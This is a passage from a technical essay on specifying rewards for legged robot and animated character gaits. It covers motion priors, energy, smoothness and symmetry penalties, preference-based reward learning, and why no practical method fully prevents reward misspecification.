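If a dataset contained only limping, AMP would reward the limp. Adding mirrored clips wouldn't help, because the data would then show limps on both sides. Whether rewarding the limp is a mistake depends on the policy's purpose, which the designer has to specify because it can't be inferred from the clips. *KinTwin* imitates people with impaired gaits so that researchers can study them, and in one case it inferred smaller torques at a person's prosthetic knee than at the intact one. A policy that corrected this asymmetry would be useless for studying those gaits.

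If no person performs the task, there may be no motion to record. The designer can compute a motion or omit the prior, as Wu and colleagues do for running and jumping. Someone must then decide which gaits should have a prior.

The hardest errors to notice are in gaits that look right but load the joints wrongly. Physics limits how large these errors can be. The total vertical force from the ground equals the body's mass times the sum of gravity and the upward acceleration of its center of mass, so if the simulated body has the right mass and moves correctly, this total must be right too. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) provides evidence that this works in practice. Its simulated person learned from movement without any data on ground forces, yet reproduced 93 percent of the variation in those forces, and 89, 78 and 94 percent of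 the variation in the torques at the hip, knee and ankle.

Motion doesn't determine every force, however. When both feet are on the ground, the legs can push against each other without visibly moving, which adds load at the joints. Impacts are also too brief for most recordings to capture. Stopping a 3-kilogram lower leg that lands at 1 m/s takes an average force of 100 newtons over 30 milliseconds, or 600 newtons over 5. At 30 frames per second, either landing can fit between two frames, so a discriminator may barely distinguish them.

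The way the policy controls its joints also affects the load. *ImpedanceMimic* (2026) compares several action spaces for imitating human movement. With fixed PD gains, the policy survived 99.8 percent of walking episodes, but its torque error was 0.55, compared with 0.38 for a policy that could also adjust how strongly its joints resisted movement. A more realistic body may also help. In *KINESIS*, Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025) argue that humanoids driven by simple torques leave out important limits of human joints and muscles. Their muscle-driven model produced muscle activity that correlated well with measurements from people.

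A robot's motors and mass differ from a person's, so matching human loads isn't the right goal for it. A designer who wants to limit impact forces or motor heating has to measure them directly, which is why torque penalties remain useful alongside a motion prior.

### The same test for energy, smoothness and symmetry

The designer of an energy penalty must also decide what counts as energy and how heavily to weight it. A poor choice can make standing still the best policy. But an energy penalty needs no recordings, so it works for a robot with an unusual body or a task that no person performs. It also penalizes wasted effort that a viewer can't see. Its weakness is that many efficient gaits look odd, and it can't distinguish the ones the designer would accept from the ones they would reject.

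Smoothness terms need even less information about the robot, but they penalize useful sudden movements as well as harmful ones, so the designer has to balance the two by choosing the weight. For torque, replacing the weighted penalty with a constraint is a real improvement, because the limit can come from the motor's specifications.

Symmetry terms move the specification problem to the mirror mapping, which the designer can check exactly by running the simulator twice, once normally and once with the state and action mirrored. If the mapping is correct and the simulated body is symmetric, the results should be mirror images. Checking only that mirroring a state twice returns the original state can miss a wrong sign, because the error cancels out. Even with a correct mapping, a symmetry term specifies very little about the gait, and a two-footed hop satisfies it.

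### Learning style from human preferences

People can often recognize a good movement that they can't describe or perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) builds a reward from such judgments, using the same method as RLHF for language models. While the policy trains, a person compares pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to judge.

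With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. No person could have demonstrated this motion for motion capture. On eight standard simulated control tasks, training with 700 comparisons per task gave results close to training with the original reward.

Using human preferences still requires someone to specify the desired behavior. The raters received one or two sentences of instructions for each task. For a four-legged body called Ant, the instructions asked them to prefer upright motion, which partly served the purpose of a reward term. This helped the policy learn faster than it did from simulated judgments based on the original reward.

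Raters also can't judge what a video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from the original tasks because people can't see torque directly. This made the comparison with human judgments fairer, but it means their raters could have taught a robot to reduce strain on its motors only if that strain showed in its movement.

The learned reward can fail on behavior the raters haven't seen, much like AMP's frozen discriminator. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behavior. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Continued feedback corrected such errors, so raters had to keep comparing behavior throughout training.

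For animation, *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) trains a critic on people's comparisons of motion clips, then uses it to improve a motion generator. Learning a single standard of quality assumes that people broadly agree. By contrast, *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) notes that users may want a robot to move differently depending on their age, their task or how comfortable they are around robots. A language model proposes several reward functions for a quadruped, and the user's comparisons help find the one that suits them.

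*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with a language model. The model uses simulator data to rank two trajectories at a time, separately for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. In simulation, quadrupeds trained on these preferences followed commands about as well as those trained with a ten-term expert reward, and sometimes better.

Much of the task-specific reward engineering remains in the form of English instructions, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as eliminating it. The instructions describe a trunk that stays at a set height, little roll and pitch, small changes in action and few stumbles. Several of these restate terms of the expert reward. Chen and colleagues also set the three weights by hand, with smoothness at 0.1 on flat and wavy ground and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. They found that performance wasn't very sensitive to the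 exact values, so reward engineering did become easier.

The check on the language model's rankings also depends on the old expert reward. The model agreed with the relevant parts of that reward in 88 percent of comparisons for velocity, 76 percent for stability and 98 percent for smoothness. When it was asked a single overall question, agreement was only 63 percent. These figures measure how well the model reproduces the expert reward, so a gait that exploited that reward would pass the same check.

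Users can also set the weights themselves, but only for the styles provided. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained a simulated humanoid with an AMP reward and five hand-written style terms: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. In their simplest version, raising the weight on one style improved its score by an average of 0.51 per unit of weight, while each of the others changed by 0.40. Part of this side effect is unavoidable because the five weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. A user who dislikes something outside the five, such as a stiff neck, has no weight to adjust.

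### What would count as a solution

The strictest standard would be a reward that never works against the designer's goals, however much it is optimized. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues' finding that a reward is "unhackable" in this sense only if it is a multiple of the true one. No practical method, including motion priors, meets this standard.

A more reasonable standard is a guarantee that training won't make the robot perform worse than some acceptable starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem provides this guarantee under conditions that AMP doesn't satisfy. For example, when the reference motions come from a dog, they don't provide a starting policy whose performance on the robot could serve as the minimum, because a dog can't control a Unitree A1.

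Motion priors make bad gaits less common and easier to notice, which falls short of solving reward misspecification. This may be enough for an animated character, where faults that nobody can see hardly matter. But a robot can wear out its joints while looking natural, so its designer also needs to measure torque, impact force and heat, preferably including some quantities that the reward leaves out.

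If the reward matched what the designer wanted, more training shouldn't make the gait worse. But Wang and colleagues saw their policies develop fast, jerky shortcuts late in training, despite the style reward and seven other penalties. They prevented this by raising the style weight over time and adding the smoothness loss, which gave the designer two more settings to choose.
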